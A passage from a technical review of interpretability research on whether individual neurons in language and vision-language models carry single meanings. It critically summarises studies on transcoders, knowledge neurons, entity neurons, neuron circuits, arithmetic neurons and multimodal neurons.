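Transcoders have the clearest advantage for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose 1,500 word pairs, such as "social security", and searched the first six layers for the one unit that best identified each pair. They checked whether the pair appeared in the text that most strongly activated this unit.

| Model | Units | Pair in the strongest example |
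|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Transcoder features | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Ordinary TopK features | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Matryoshka TopK features | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Neurons in routed experts | 20.1% |

In the two dense models, almost no pair had a dedicated neuron. Probes could still distinguish the pairs from similar text, so the neurons did carry information about them. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* had found both results in Pythia.

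The transcoders' advantage depends heavily on how researchers train them. The Matryoshka version for Qwen, which is trained to reconstruct the output from smaller subsets of its features as well as from the full set, yielded about eight times as many pairs as the ordinary version.

The result was reversed for broader properties. On 113 classification tasks covering sentiment, programming languages, toxicity and other properties, single neurons had a higher average score than single transcoder features in all eight models tested. In Gemma 3 4B, neurons did better on 70 tasks and features on 18, with no clear difference on the rest. Ye et al. found a slight advantage for SAE features, but on a smaller and less reliable set of tasks. A researcher may therefore not need a transcoder to detect a common topic, but probably does need one to detect a rare phrase in a dense model. Shabalin and Piotrowski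 warn that some of the higher-scoring neurons may respond only to something that tends to occur with the concept.

One of their examples shows how a transcoder can separate meanings that neurons mix. They asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and examined the active neurons in layer 22. They found three neurons related to "red", but none was specific to it. Neuron 5039 mixes "red" with "transparent", another is for colours in general, and the third is for words that sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy".

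A TopK transcoder that they had trained themselves had two features whose strongest examples contained only the word "red", and neither copied a single neuron. The output direction of one of these features was approximately

0.68 × (red or transparent) + 0.38 × (colours) + two smaller contributions

This combination had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature's direction, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The feature seems to combine the neurons so that their shared meaning is kept. Shabalin and Piotrowski present this as preliminary evidence that some neurons are polysemantic and that transcoders can help, but they are unsure whether the original model uses "red" as a single feature.

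Mixture-of-experts models may need learned features less, because they have so many neurons. The neurons in Gemma 4's experts yielded about as many word pairs as the better Qwen transcoder. A single layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, or 263,168 units counting both signs, about as many as a typical transcoder has features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder on one such layer, it had close copies of only 25.6 percent of the layer's neurons. They advise against using transcoders of this size for mixture-of-experts models, though they tested only one layer of one model.

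## Does changing one neuron, or a few, change what the model says?

Experiments that change neurons' activations or weights show that small groups of neurons, and occasionally single ones, control particular predictions. They provide much less evidence about whether each of those neurons has a single meaning.

### Knowledge neurons

The best-known claim of this kind is about facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, built on Geva et al.'s idea that feed-forward layers work as memories, and looked for the neurons that hold facts such as the capital of Ireland. They used a version of BERT with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. BERT can fill in blanks, so they gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __" and scored how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the right answer:

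Attr = ā ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα

Here ā is the neuron's normal activation, P(a) is the probability of the right answer when the researchers set the activation to a, and P′ is the derivative of P. As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation goes from zero to its normal value, and the integral adds up the changes in probability along the way. This method is called integrated gradients.

Suppose the probability rises from 0.45 to 0.60 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays level up to the normal activation of 3. The derivative at 3 is zero, even though the neuron affects the probability. But the average derivative between 0 and 3 is 0.05, and multiplying it by 3 gives a score of 0.15, which is how much the probability would fall if we ablated the neuron by setting it to zero. For a single neuron, the score equals the effect of ablation.

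Some high-scoring neurons might respond to a prompt's wording instead of the fact. To filter these out, Dai et al. phrased each fact in several ways and kept only the neurons that scored highly for most of the phrasings. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Dai et al. adjusted their cut-off for each relation until the average was between two and five, so the number isn't evidence that BERT needs about four neurons to store a fact.

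When Dai et al. set a fact's neurons to zero, the probability of the right answer fell by 29 percent on average, which would take a probability of 50 percent down to about 35. Doubling the neurons' activations raised the probability by 31 percent. Some effect was almost guaranteed, since the researchers had picked these neurons for their influence on this probability. The control is more informative, because setting neurons picked for their high activations to zero lowered the probability by only 1.5 percent. So a neuron can be very active on a prompt and hardly affect the answer, which makes it risky to infer a neuron's role from its activations alone.

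Text from the web gave better evidence that the neurons are linked to the facts themselves. A fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.49 in text that mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.02 in text found by searching only for the first part. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts of different kinds shared almost none. Some of the neurons for Dublin may therefore represent "capital of" more than they represent Dublin.

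Dai et al. also tried to rewrite facts. They subtracted the word vector of the old answer from each neuron's value and added eight times the word vector of a new answer. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34 percent of cases, and in none when they edited random neurons instead. However, adding a large multiple of a word's vector to the value of any active neuron near the output will tend to make the model more likely to predict that word, whether or not the neuron held the old fact.

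In a last test, they tried to erase whole relations by setting 20 value vectors to zero. Perplexity roughly doubled on places of birth, from 1,450 to 2,996, and rose only 1 percent on other relations. But a perplexity of 1,450 means BERT was already about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,450 equally likely words, so there was little knowledge to erase. For citizenship, which BERT predicted much better, perplexity rose from 28 to 38.

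### Facts, or words that go together?

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar. In sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", the method found one neuron in BERT for the singular words "this" and "that", and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including "both" and "several", which the search hadn't used.

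It also made "scattered" less likely. That word can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often describes a plural one. Niu et al. concluded that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. The neuron could still have a single meaning, since "words that usually go with plural nouns" covers all of these cases.

The effects were too small to change many answers. Suppressing the neurons reversed BERT's preference for the grammatical word in at most 5.2 percent of sentences. For facts, Niu et al. cite earlier tests in two other models, where editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer 1.7 to 47.9 percent of the time.

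Niu et al. also questioned whether successful edits change knowledge at all. They used ROME, which rewrites a feed-forward layer's weights and doesn't target single neurons. After an edit made GPT-2 XL name Rome as Canada's capital, the model still wrote that Ottawa was the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. They argue that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. The model may instead store the same fact several times for different wordings, so that the edit changed only one copy. Either way, "the capital of Canada" would be too broad a label for the edited part.

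*Knowledge Localization* (2024) found that some facts have no fixed set of knowledge neurons. It proposes that the neurons are associated with the query rather than the fact, and that attention helps select them. Dai et al. would have missed much of this variation because they discarded neurons that mattered for only a few phrasings.

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) scored neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small on 20 prompts about different facts. Neurons that store particular facts should differ between prompts, but eight neurons were each among the 20 highest-scoring in at least 16 prompts. Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. Balogh suggests that these neurons promote common function words, so removing them makes the answer more probable.

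By the formula above, removing a single neuron with a large positive score should lower the right answer's probability. The rise therefore suggests that the neurons behave differently as a group or that the ranking ignored the sign of the scores. Twenty prompts and one layer are also limited evidence against knowledge neurons in general, and Dai et al. had found almost no overlap between the neurons for different kinds of facts in BERT. But the result shows that a neuron can strongly influence an answer without storing it.

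### One neuron for one person

Later work found larger effects from single neurons. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for entity cells, their term for neurons that stand for a person or place. For each of 200 well-known entities, they gave Qwen2.5-7B several prompts, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They then picked the neuron that activated most strongly and consistently at the entity's name, compared with its activation on general prompts. Of these neurons, 99 percent were in the first six layers.

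One way to suppress a neuron is to multiply its activation by a negative number. When the factor was −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Barack Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppression was similarly selective for 131 of the 200 entities tested.

They then tried the reverse by replacing the name in a question with X, giving X the average vector of many entities, and activating one neuron, for example the Obama neuron in a question about X's spouse. For 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the real name, the right answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens 63 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent when they activated another entity's neuron.

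This is good evidence that one neuron's output can direct the model to facts about one entity, but weaker evidence that the neuron is necessary. Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 changes the residual stream four times as much as ordinary ablation, which sets the activation to zero. For an activation of 2 and a value vector v, the changes are −8v and −2v. The researchers also chose the strength of the activation separately for each entity, and the effects were weaker in the other six models they tested. The comparison with other famous people shows that an effect is selective among entities, but an Obama neuron could still have an unrelated function in other text.

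### When is a set of neurons enough?

Many behaviours depend on too many neurons for a search like this to work. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for sets of neurons, called circuits, and judged them by two standard measures, faithfulness and completeness.

Both start from a number, m, that measures how strongly the model shows a behaviour. For subject-verb agreement, m is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the incorrect one. The researchers measure m in four conditions: with the model intact, with all neurons set to their average activations (m₀), with all neurons except the circuit's set to their averages, and with only the circuit's neurons set to their averages.

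Faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m₀) / (m of the intact model − m₀)

Completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m₀) / (m of the intact model − m₀)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. Suppose m is 5 in the intact model and 1 with every neuron ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.6 and the model without the circuit gives 1.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

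Completeness is needed because a model may have a backup mechanism. Suppose either of two sets of neurons can make the verb agree with its subject. Keeping only the first set gives a faithfulness near 1. Removing the first set leaves the second in place, so completeness is also near 1. A researcher who measured only faithfulness would mistake the first set for the whole mechanism.

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two. These circuits were far smaller than those made of feed-forward outputs and about as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features. Results were similar in two Gemma 2 models.

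Part of the improvement came from a better way of choosing neurons. With integrated gradients, Arora et al. still needed somewhat more neurons than SAE features. They then switched to RelP, which scores every neuron in a single backward pass by treating attention patterns, normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of each gate as constants. RelP also halves the gradient at each gated neuron, because the neuron's activation is a product of two inputs and an ordinary gradient would count the product twice.

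The figure of 200 neurons applies to a narrow task. The sentences follow four templates, such as "The secretaries near the cars have", and the attention layers keep working. Setting a neuron to its average also preserves whatever the sentences have in common. The 200 neurons therefore only need to carry the difference between singular and plural, not everything the model uses to choose a verb.

### From Dallas to Austin

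Arora et al. also studied the two-step question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their search in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct returned 257 neurons. They manually excluded 12 neurons from their circuits, and selected 23 of the 257 because their automatic descriptions seemed relevant. They sorted these 23 into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

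Multiplying a group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the groups' labels. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

However, the groups' labels don't always match their neurons' labels. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons is for words ending in "un". That neuron can help produce "Austin" without representing the city. The researchers also chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, so readers can learn little from the diagram about the other 234.

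One neuron in layer 23, described as the word "is" in text about state capitals, had a large effect by itself. Arora et al. multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 in 50 questions like the one about Dallas, and in most of them could change the top answer from the capital to the state, which for Dallas would mean "Texas" instead of "Austin". This is a milder intervention than Yona et al.'s because the factors were never negative. The result shows that the neuron matters for naming capitals in this type of question, but not whether it also does something unrelated elsewhere.

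### Groups that recur across millions of prompts

Shilov and colleagues grouped the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B without choosing a task in advance. For each of their ten million prompts, they multiplied every neuron's activation by the gradient of the log probability of the model's top prediction, and kept the five neurons with the largest products in each layer. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the linked neurons into groups of up to 128.

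They tested the groups on new prompts by measuring how far each intervention moved the model's prediction. Their measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. A group had to meet three conditions in at least one layer:

- Removing the group changes the prediction substantially.
- Removing the layer's other neurons but keeping the group hardly changes it.
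- Removing nearly all of the layer's neurons, including the group, changes it substantially.

The third condition rules out layers that don't matter for the prompt, because keeping any group of neurons in those layers would seem to be enough. In the second and third conditions, the researchers always kept a few neurons that are important on a large share of prompts.

On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel gave a median divergence of 4.99. Removing all but ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, keeping these six and four of the neurons that are almost always important, gave a median of only 0.053. The group's effect is also specific, since "an" ended 99.7 percent of the prompts on which the larger group containing it passed the tests.

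The researchers then tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts, with the other neurons in those layers still removed.

| Neurons kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Only the layer 14 neuron | 0.68 |
| Only the layer 14 and layer 5 neurons | 0.07 |
| Only the layer 5 and layer 12 neurons | about 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron has by far the largest effect when it is the only one left, yet removing it from the full group has almost no effect. Shilov et al. call this "redundant voting". But in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

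The researchers shuffled neurons between groups, keeping each group's size and layers the same, to see how much of the 10.3 percent of prompts with at least one explained layer could be due to chance. In a smaller run on one million prompts, the shuffled groups covered 2.9 percent and the real ones 9.9 percent, so most of the coverage is not due to chance. But explaining one layer is far from explaining a prediction, and only 3.3 percent of prompts had a group that explained 12 or more layers.

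Few of the groups resemble semantic features. A language model sorted the groups from one clustering run by function. Those that promote the vocabulary of a topic, such as football, made up 9 percent of the groups and covered 3 percent of the explained prompts. Most of the rest involved common phrases, word suppression, formatting or grammar. The method may miss topics that depend on more neurons, and it examines only the last token of each prompt.

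### Neurons that add

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) worked out in more detail how a small group of neurons divides up a task. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same neurons in layer 18 to add ordinary numbers, hours and days of the week.

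To choose these neurons, the researchers first found a few directions in the residual stream that carry the answer, by checking that swapping them between two prompts also swapped the answers. They then selected the 28 neurons in layer 18 (0.2 percent of the layer) whose value vectors lie mostly along these directions.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 neurons kept in layer 18 | The 28 neurons set to zero | Chance |
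|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |

Shilov et al.'s scoring method, which does not rely on an arithmetic task, also ranked many of these neurons highly. Its top 40 neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 on addition and 14 of the 15 that Feucht et al. had linked to weekdays.

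The neurons represent the answer only in combination. Each neuron's activation rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A neuron with a period of 5 responds similarly to sums of 4, 9, 14 and 19. Together, neurons that share a period indicate the remainder when the sum is divided by that period. If the sum is even and leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, its last digit must be 4. Neurons with longer periods help distinguish 14 from 4 and 24.

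Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers set just these two to zero, some of the probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, for example from February to January or March.

Such neurons are hard to classify as monosemantic or polysemantic. One neuron's strongest examples could include months, clock times and sums, and a reader might conclude that it has several meanings, although it does the same thing each time. Tigges et al.'s approach of examining how the network uses a neuron would suit this case better than comparing passages. But Feucht et al. tested these neurons only on arithmetic and calendar questions, so the neurons may do something different in ordinary prose.

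### What can an ablation tell us about meaning?

Redundancy can hide a neuron's contribution when that neuron is ablated alone. Suppose a model is choosing between two words, and three neurons each add 2 to the lead of the right word's score over the other's. With all three active, the lead is 6 and the right word has a probability of 99.8 percent. The probability falls to 98.2 percent with one neuron ablated, 88 percent with two, and 50 percent with all three. Ablating any one of them changes the probability by less than two points, although each provides a third of the lead.

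A null result from ablating one neuron is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has no role. Removing the French neuron from the largest Pythia model had little effect, but the neuron may still have a role. Measuring scores instead of probabilities, as Arora et al. did, would reveal each neuron's share in the example. It wouldn't help if another neuron became active only after the first was removed, so researchers also need to remove neurons together.

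A large effect doesn't show that a neuron has a single meaning either. Suppose a neuron helps verbs agree with plural subjects and also helps close HTML tags. If every test sentence measured agreement, ablating the neuron would appear to damage only agreement, and the neuron could belong to a circuit with perfect faithfulness and completeness. Finding the HTML function would require ablating the neuron on a broad sample of text and checking which predictions suffered most. If 300 of the 1,000 worst-affected predictions were verbs and 700 were closing tags, "plural subjects" would describe less than a third of what the neuron does.

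Shilov et al.'s search covers a broad sample, but it assigns each neuron to only one group at each setting of the clustering algorithm. As they acknowledge, this can hide cases where a neuron takes part in several mechanisms.

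## Do neurons in vision-language models respond to the same concept in images and text?

A vision-language model processes images as well as text, which gives researchers another way to check a neuron's label. If a neuron represents horses, it should fire on both a picture of a horse and the word "horse". Several studies have found neurons that link pictures with related words. But most of these studies examined images together with their captions, or chose neurons for the words they promote, and neither approach can show that a neuron represents the same concept in both images and text.

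### How a language model reads an image

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, describe the usual design, which has three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a vector. A projector, often a single matrix or a small network, converts these vectors to the width of the language model's residual stream. The language model then receives the projected patches and the text tokens as one sequence:

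p₁, p₂, …, pₘ, e₁, e₂, …, eₙ

Here pᵢ is the projected vector for patch i, and eⱼ is the ordinary vector for text token j. Each feed-forward layer applies the same keys and values at every position, so a neuron has an activation for each patch and each text token.

Developers train the model on captioned pictures to make the captions more probable. In the simplest version, they adjust only the projector, and the language model keeps the weights it learned from text. The training loss covers only the words of the caption, so the model never has to predict anything at a patch. A neuron that promotes "horse" at a patch therefore can't make the model write "horse" there, and attention has to carry the information to where the model writes the caption.

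A test of specificity is harder for a neuron to pass when it covers images as well as text. A neuron that fires on horses in text and on fences in pictures is polysemantic, even if its strongest text examples share an obvious theme and its strongest image examples do too.

They also create a new source of error, because attention copies information from the picture to the words that follow it. Suppose one coordinate of the stream records the current word, and another records what attention has copied from the picture. At the word "horse", the stream is (2, 2) after a photo of a horse and (2, 0) in plain text. A ReLU neuron with the key (0, 1) has an activation of 2 after the photo and 0 in plain text. Someone who studied only captioned photos would conclude that the neuron responds to the word "horse", when it responds only to the picture. Researchers have to test images and text separately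 to rule this out.

### The Spider-Man neuron

The best-known multimodal neurons come from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found CLIP neurons that respond to the same subject in very different forms. OpenAI's summary, *Multimodal neurons*, describes one that responds to a spider, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man, and to a picture of the written word "spider". It compares this neuron to a human brain cell that responds to photos and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her name.

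These neurons belong to CLIP's image encoder. The version that Goh et al. studied is a convolutional network, an older design for processing images, so its neurons are not feed-forward neurons in a transformer. The encoder receives only pixels, so the Spider-Man neuron responds to the shapes of the letters and never to a text token. This result shows that one neuron can respond to both a thing and its written name, but not that neurons in a language model do so.

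Goh and colleagues could interpret most of the neurons from the images that activated them most strongly. It is less certain that each neuron responds only to the concept those images suggest. Cammarata, who worked on the study, noticed that what a neuron responds to sometimes changes abruptly between medium and strong activations, so the strongest images may not show what it responds to at weaker activations. CLIP also did not represent every concept with a single neuron. It could often recognise photos of San Francisco, but the researchers found no neuron for the city.

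The causal evidence is indirect. A finance neuron in CLIP responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". When text that activates this neuron was added to a picture of a dog, CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. But the text also affects many other neurons, so we can't attribute the mistake to this one alone.

### Image patches in, words out

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, searched the feed-forward layers of GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers of 16,384 neurons each, for neurons that respond to the same concept in images and text. GPT-J had been trained only on text, and the image encoder, BEIT, only on images. A single trained matrix connected the two by converting BEIT's vector for each of 196 image patches from 1,024 numbers to 4,096. GPT-J's weights stayed frozen, so any neuron that responds sensibly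 to images must be reusing a key it learned from text.

The researchers had the model write a caption, took the caption's first noun, c, and scored each neuron at each patch:

g = Z · ∂y_c/∂Z

Z is the neuron's value at that patch before the nonlinearity, and y_c is the score the model gives the noun when writing the caption. The product estimates how much the noun's score would fall if the researchers ablated the neuron. Unlike Dai et al.'s score for knowledge neurons, the estimate uses the slope at a single point, so it can miss a neuron whose effect has levelled off.

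For each image, Schwettmann et al. took the 100 neurons with the highest scores and projected their values onto the vocabulary. One neuron in layer 14 fires on horses and promotes "horses", "racing" and "ponies". But only about half of the selected neurons promoted mostly English words of three or more letters, and the researchers left the rest out of this analysis. Some of the excluded neurons seem to matter for captions in general. *Supplemental Material for Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) lists the 20 highest-scoring entries for each of seven images, and a neuron that promotes "Advertisements" and fragments such as "lihood" appears for five of them.

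The researchers used two automatic measures to check whether the words fitted the images. BERTScore compares the words with human captions of the image, and CLIPScore compares them with the image itself.

| Words compared | BERTScore | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons' words, paired with random images | 0.363 | 21.7 |
| Neurons' words, paired with the right images | 0.385 | 23.4 |
| The model's own captions | 0.525 | 23.6 |

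The words associated with the neurons match the correct image better than a random one. Their CLIPScores are almost as high as those of the model's captions, but this comparison uses the best-scoring neuron for each image. The model's captions are also a weak baseline, since nouns taken from human captions scored higher, at 27.9.

The tests of selectivity are more convincing. In all 12 object categories tested, the neurons' activations matched the object's outline better than those of random neurons from the same layers. In another test, the researchers chose neurons using training images from ten categories, then measured their average activation on new images. The neurons were most active on their own category. Because this test uses averages, it doesn't rely only on the strongest examples. But ten very different categories are easy to tell apart, and a neuron that responds to animals in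 general could be mistaken for one that responds to a single species.

Schwettmann and colleagues then ablated neurons in order of their scores. Removing the top 6,400, about 1.4 percent of the model's neurons, lowered the noun's probability by 80 percent on average. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers barely changed it.

| Original caption | Top 50 removed | Top 800 removed | Top 6,400 removed |
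|---|---|---|---|
| a dog with a cat | a dog and a cat | a tiger and a tiger | a tiger |
| a man surfing on a wave | a man in a kayak on a lake | a man in a kayak | a girl in the water |
| a cake with a message written on it | unchanged | a cake | the day |

All three captions stayed the same when the researchers removed 6,400 random neurons. As with Dai et al.'s knowledge neurons, removing the selected neurons was likely to have some effect because of how the researchers had chosen them. Random neurons are also a weaker control than the highly active ones Dai et al. used, since many of the random neurons may have been nearly inactive.

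The ablations are good evidence that the selected neurons matter as a group, but they also count against the idea that a concept is confined to a small set of neurons. The caption still mentioned the cake after the researchers removed 800 neurons. For another image, the highest-scoring neurons promoted words for mammals, birds, aircraft, boats and insects, so the model probably produces a noun by combining broad or imprecise signals from many neurons.

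The researchers also did not examine which text activates a neuron, only which pictures activate it and which words its value promotes. GPT-J was trained only on text, so the horse neuron must have had some use there. It may respond to the word "horse" or to something else that often comes before words about horses.

### How much meaning reaches the language model?

Schwettmann et al. also tested whether the projector had already translated the patches into words. They compared each projected patch with GPT-J's input vectors for text tokens, and the closest tokens fitted the image no better than the tokens closest to random vectors. They concluded that the translation happens inside the language model.

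More recent work by Krojer and colleagues suggests that the comparison was too narrow. They compared patches with vectors recorded inside the language model while it read about three million short descriptions of images. Across 15 vision-language models and all the layers they studied, 68 percent of patches had a recognisable match among the five closest words. The figure was 32 percent when they compared patches with the model's input vectors, and 24 percent when they projected patches onto the vocabulary.

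The 68 percent figure comes from a lenient test, because GPT-5, which judged the matches, could accept a word for something elsewhere in the picture. GPT-5 also judged the other two methods, so the differences between the three are still informative. Krojer et al. did not use BEIT in their controlled experiments, but one of their encoders, DINOv2, was also trained without text.

Patches in the early layers were most similar to text vectors from the middle layers, roughly layers 8 to 16. This may help explain how neurons that learned from text can respond to images. The projector seems to output vectors that resemble partly processed text, which neurons in the middle layers already handle.

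### From a cat to a monkey

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023) studied LLaVA and InstructBLIP in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*. They scored each neuron at the last position before the model writes a noun. The score is the neuron's activation multiplied by its value vector's static score for that noun, as in Geva et al. (2022).

Both studies call their neurons multimodal, but they measured different things. Schwettmann et al. scored neurons at the image patches, and most of the neurons they found were in layers 5 to 10 of 28. Pan et al. scored neurons as the model generated text, and most of theirs were in the upper layers. Schwettmann et al.'s neurons help the model recognise what a patch shows, while Pan et al.'s help it produce the word.

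Pan and colleagues' tests of meaning are partly circular. They report that the selected neurons promote words related to the noun, but the score favours such neurons. To test specificity, they compared how much each neuron contributed to the ten words it promotes most and to ten random words. In LLaVA, the averages were 2.333 and 0.014, respectively. Any value vector gives higher scores to its top words than to random ones, so this difference does not show that a neuron fires only on one concept.

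Comparing images of the same object is more useful. For each of several common nouns, the researchers took five images of the object and listed the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each image. In LLaVA, more than 20 percent of the neurons were on all five lists, and in InstructBLIP the share was mostly above 40 percent. In the example images, the neurons were also most active on the patches that show the object, which connects the pictured object to the word.

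To test whether these neurons affect captions, Pan et al. added random noise to the value vectors of the five highest-scoring neurons for a noun. In their example, this changed the caption for a picture of a tree and sometimes turned it into gibberish, while noise in five random neurons had no effect. They then adjusted the values of selected neurons to promote a different noun, which changed the caption "a white cat sleeping in a tree" to "a white monkey sleeping in a tree".

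In another example, the researchers used one photo of a bird to edit neurons in LLaVA so that it said "cat" instead of "bird". The edited model also called the bird in a second photo a cat, but its caption for a river stayed the same. The edited neurons must therefore be active for both birds and have little effect on the river caption. But as with Dai et al.'s edits to facts, rewriting the value of almost any active neuron near the output could change the next word. The researchers could have tested the edited model on text alone, with a question such as which animals build nests. If the same neurons produce "bird" for both images and text, the model's answer should change too.

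### Sorting the neurons of LLaVA and InternVL

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, examined all 352,256 feed-forward neurons in LLaVA 1.5 7B and all 458,752 in InternVL 2.5 8B, instead of selecting neurons for particular nouns. They used about 23,000 photos with detailed descriptions from LLaVA's training set.

For each neuron, they kept the 50 samples, each a photo with its description, that activated it most strongly. They counted a sample as activating the neuron visually if its activation exceeded a threshold on more than four image patches, and textually if its activation exceeded a slightly higher threshold on more than two text tokens. They labeled samples that met both conditions multimodal and samples that met neither unknown. If 45 of a neuron's 50 samples were multimodal, they assigned it a 90 percent probability of being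 multimodal.

For each type, the table shows how many neurons had a probability above 80 percent and the scores of their descriptions. I explain the scores below.

| Type | Share in LLaVA | Share in InternVL | Description score in LLaVA | Description score in InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% | 0.160 | 0.148 |
| Text | 14.2% | 5.6% | 0.240 | 0.194 |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | 3.5% | 0.235 | 0.185 |
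| Unknown | 5.7% | 12.8% | – | – |
| No type above 80% | 69.2% | 69.5% | – | – |

More than two-thirds of the neurons in each model had no clear type. The clearly visual or textual neurons were mostly in the early and middle layers, and the multimodal ones were more common in the upper layers.

The shares depend on how Xu et al. counted tokens. LLaVA's tokeniser splits "doughnuts" into four pieces, so a single mention can meet the condition for text, but "tie" is one token and would have to appear three times. A neuron that fires only on the word "tie", once per description, would be classed as unknown. Some unknown neurons could therefore be among the most selective in the model, although Xu et al. suggest that unknown neurons may be redundant.

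Their pruning test supports this doubt. They removed the 14.6 percent of LLaVA's neurons that were most likely to be unknown, and its accuracy on questions about images fell from 65.6 to 58.9 percent. Removing the same number of neurons at random lowered it to 54.3 percent. Unknown neurons therefore matter less than average, but they are not redundant.

Another weakness is how Xu and colleagues measured activation. They recorded the output of the activation function, which is apparently only the gate value, since both language models have gated layers. The gate value doesn't determine the sign of the neuron's full activation, so a neuron's gate could be open for both a picture and a word while the neuron has opposite effects on the residual stream.

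### How well do the image and text meanings agree?

Xu et al. scored descriptions of neurons much as Bills et al. had done for GPT-2 XL. They gave GPT-4o five of the 20 samples that most strongly activated a neuron, with the active parts of each image highlighted, and had it summarise in one sentence what the neuron responds to. They then predicted the neuron's activations on five others from the top 20, using GPT-4o for the text and Grounded SAM 2, a tool that outlines objects matching a phrase, for the images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. For multimodal neurons, it is the average of the image and text correlations.

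A correlation of 0.235 accounts for less than 6 percent of the variation in activations. For each type, the researchers chose 800 neurons that fit it especially clearly, and they tested only strong samples, so a typical neuron would probably score lower. They did not test descriptions of other neurons as a control, so it is hard to tell how much of the score reflects the neuron itself.

The score also can't show whether a neuron responds to the same concept in text and images, because it averages the two correlations. A neuron with correlations of 0.47 for text and 0 for images gets the same score as one with 0.235 for both. And because GPT-4o had to cover images and text in one sentence, it may have described a common theme where there was none.

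The evidence that neurons respond to the same concept in images and text comes from inspection. Xu et al. report that the highlighted patches and words "usually" matched, and give examples of neurons for ties, doughnuts, and airplanes and airports. The match is looser in other examples. One neuron is active on patches that show zebras and on words such as "walking" and "standing", so it could represent an animal in images and an action in text. Another multimodal neuron responds to both doughnuts and carrots, so it is polysemantic unless we count food as one concept.

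Since each text describes the photo beside it, some agreement between the image patches and words that activate a neuron is almost inevitable. Suppose a neuron fires on the largest object in any photo and on the main noun in any description. It would fire on doughnuts and the word "doughnuts" in one sample, and on zebras and the word "zebras" in the next. The patches and words would match in every sample, although the neuron represents neither concept. Comparing the patches from one sample with the words from another would reveal this.

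By the four tests, the study gives moderate evidence that some neurons are readable in both images and text. It gives little evidence about specificity, because the researchers classified and described neurons using only the samples that activated them most strongly. They did not check whether other neurons respond to the same concepts. The pruning test is causal, but it removed thousands of neurons at once and measured general accuracy, so it can't link any individual neuron to a concept.

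### Testing the two inputs separately

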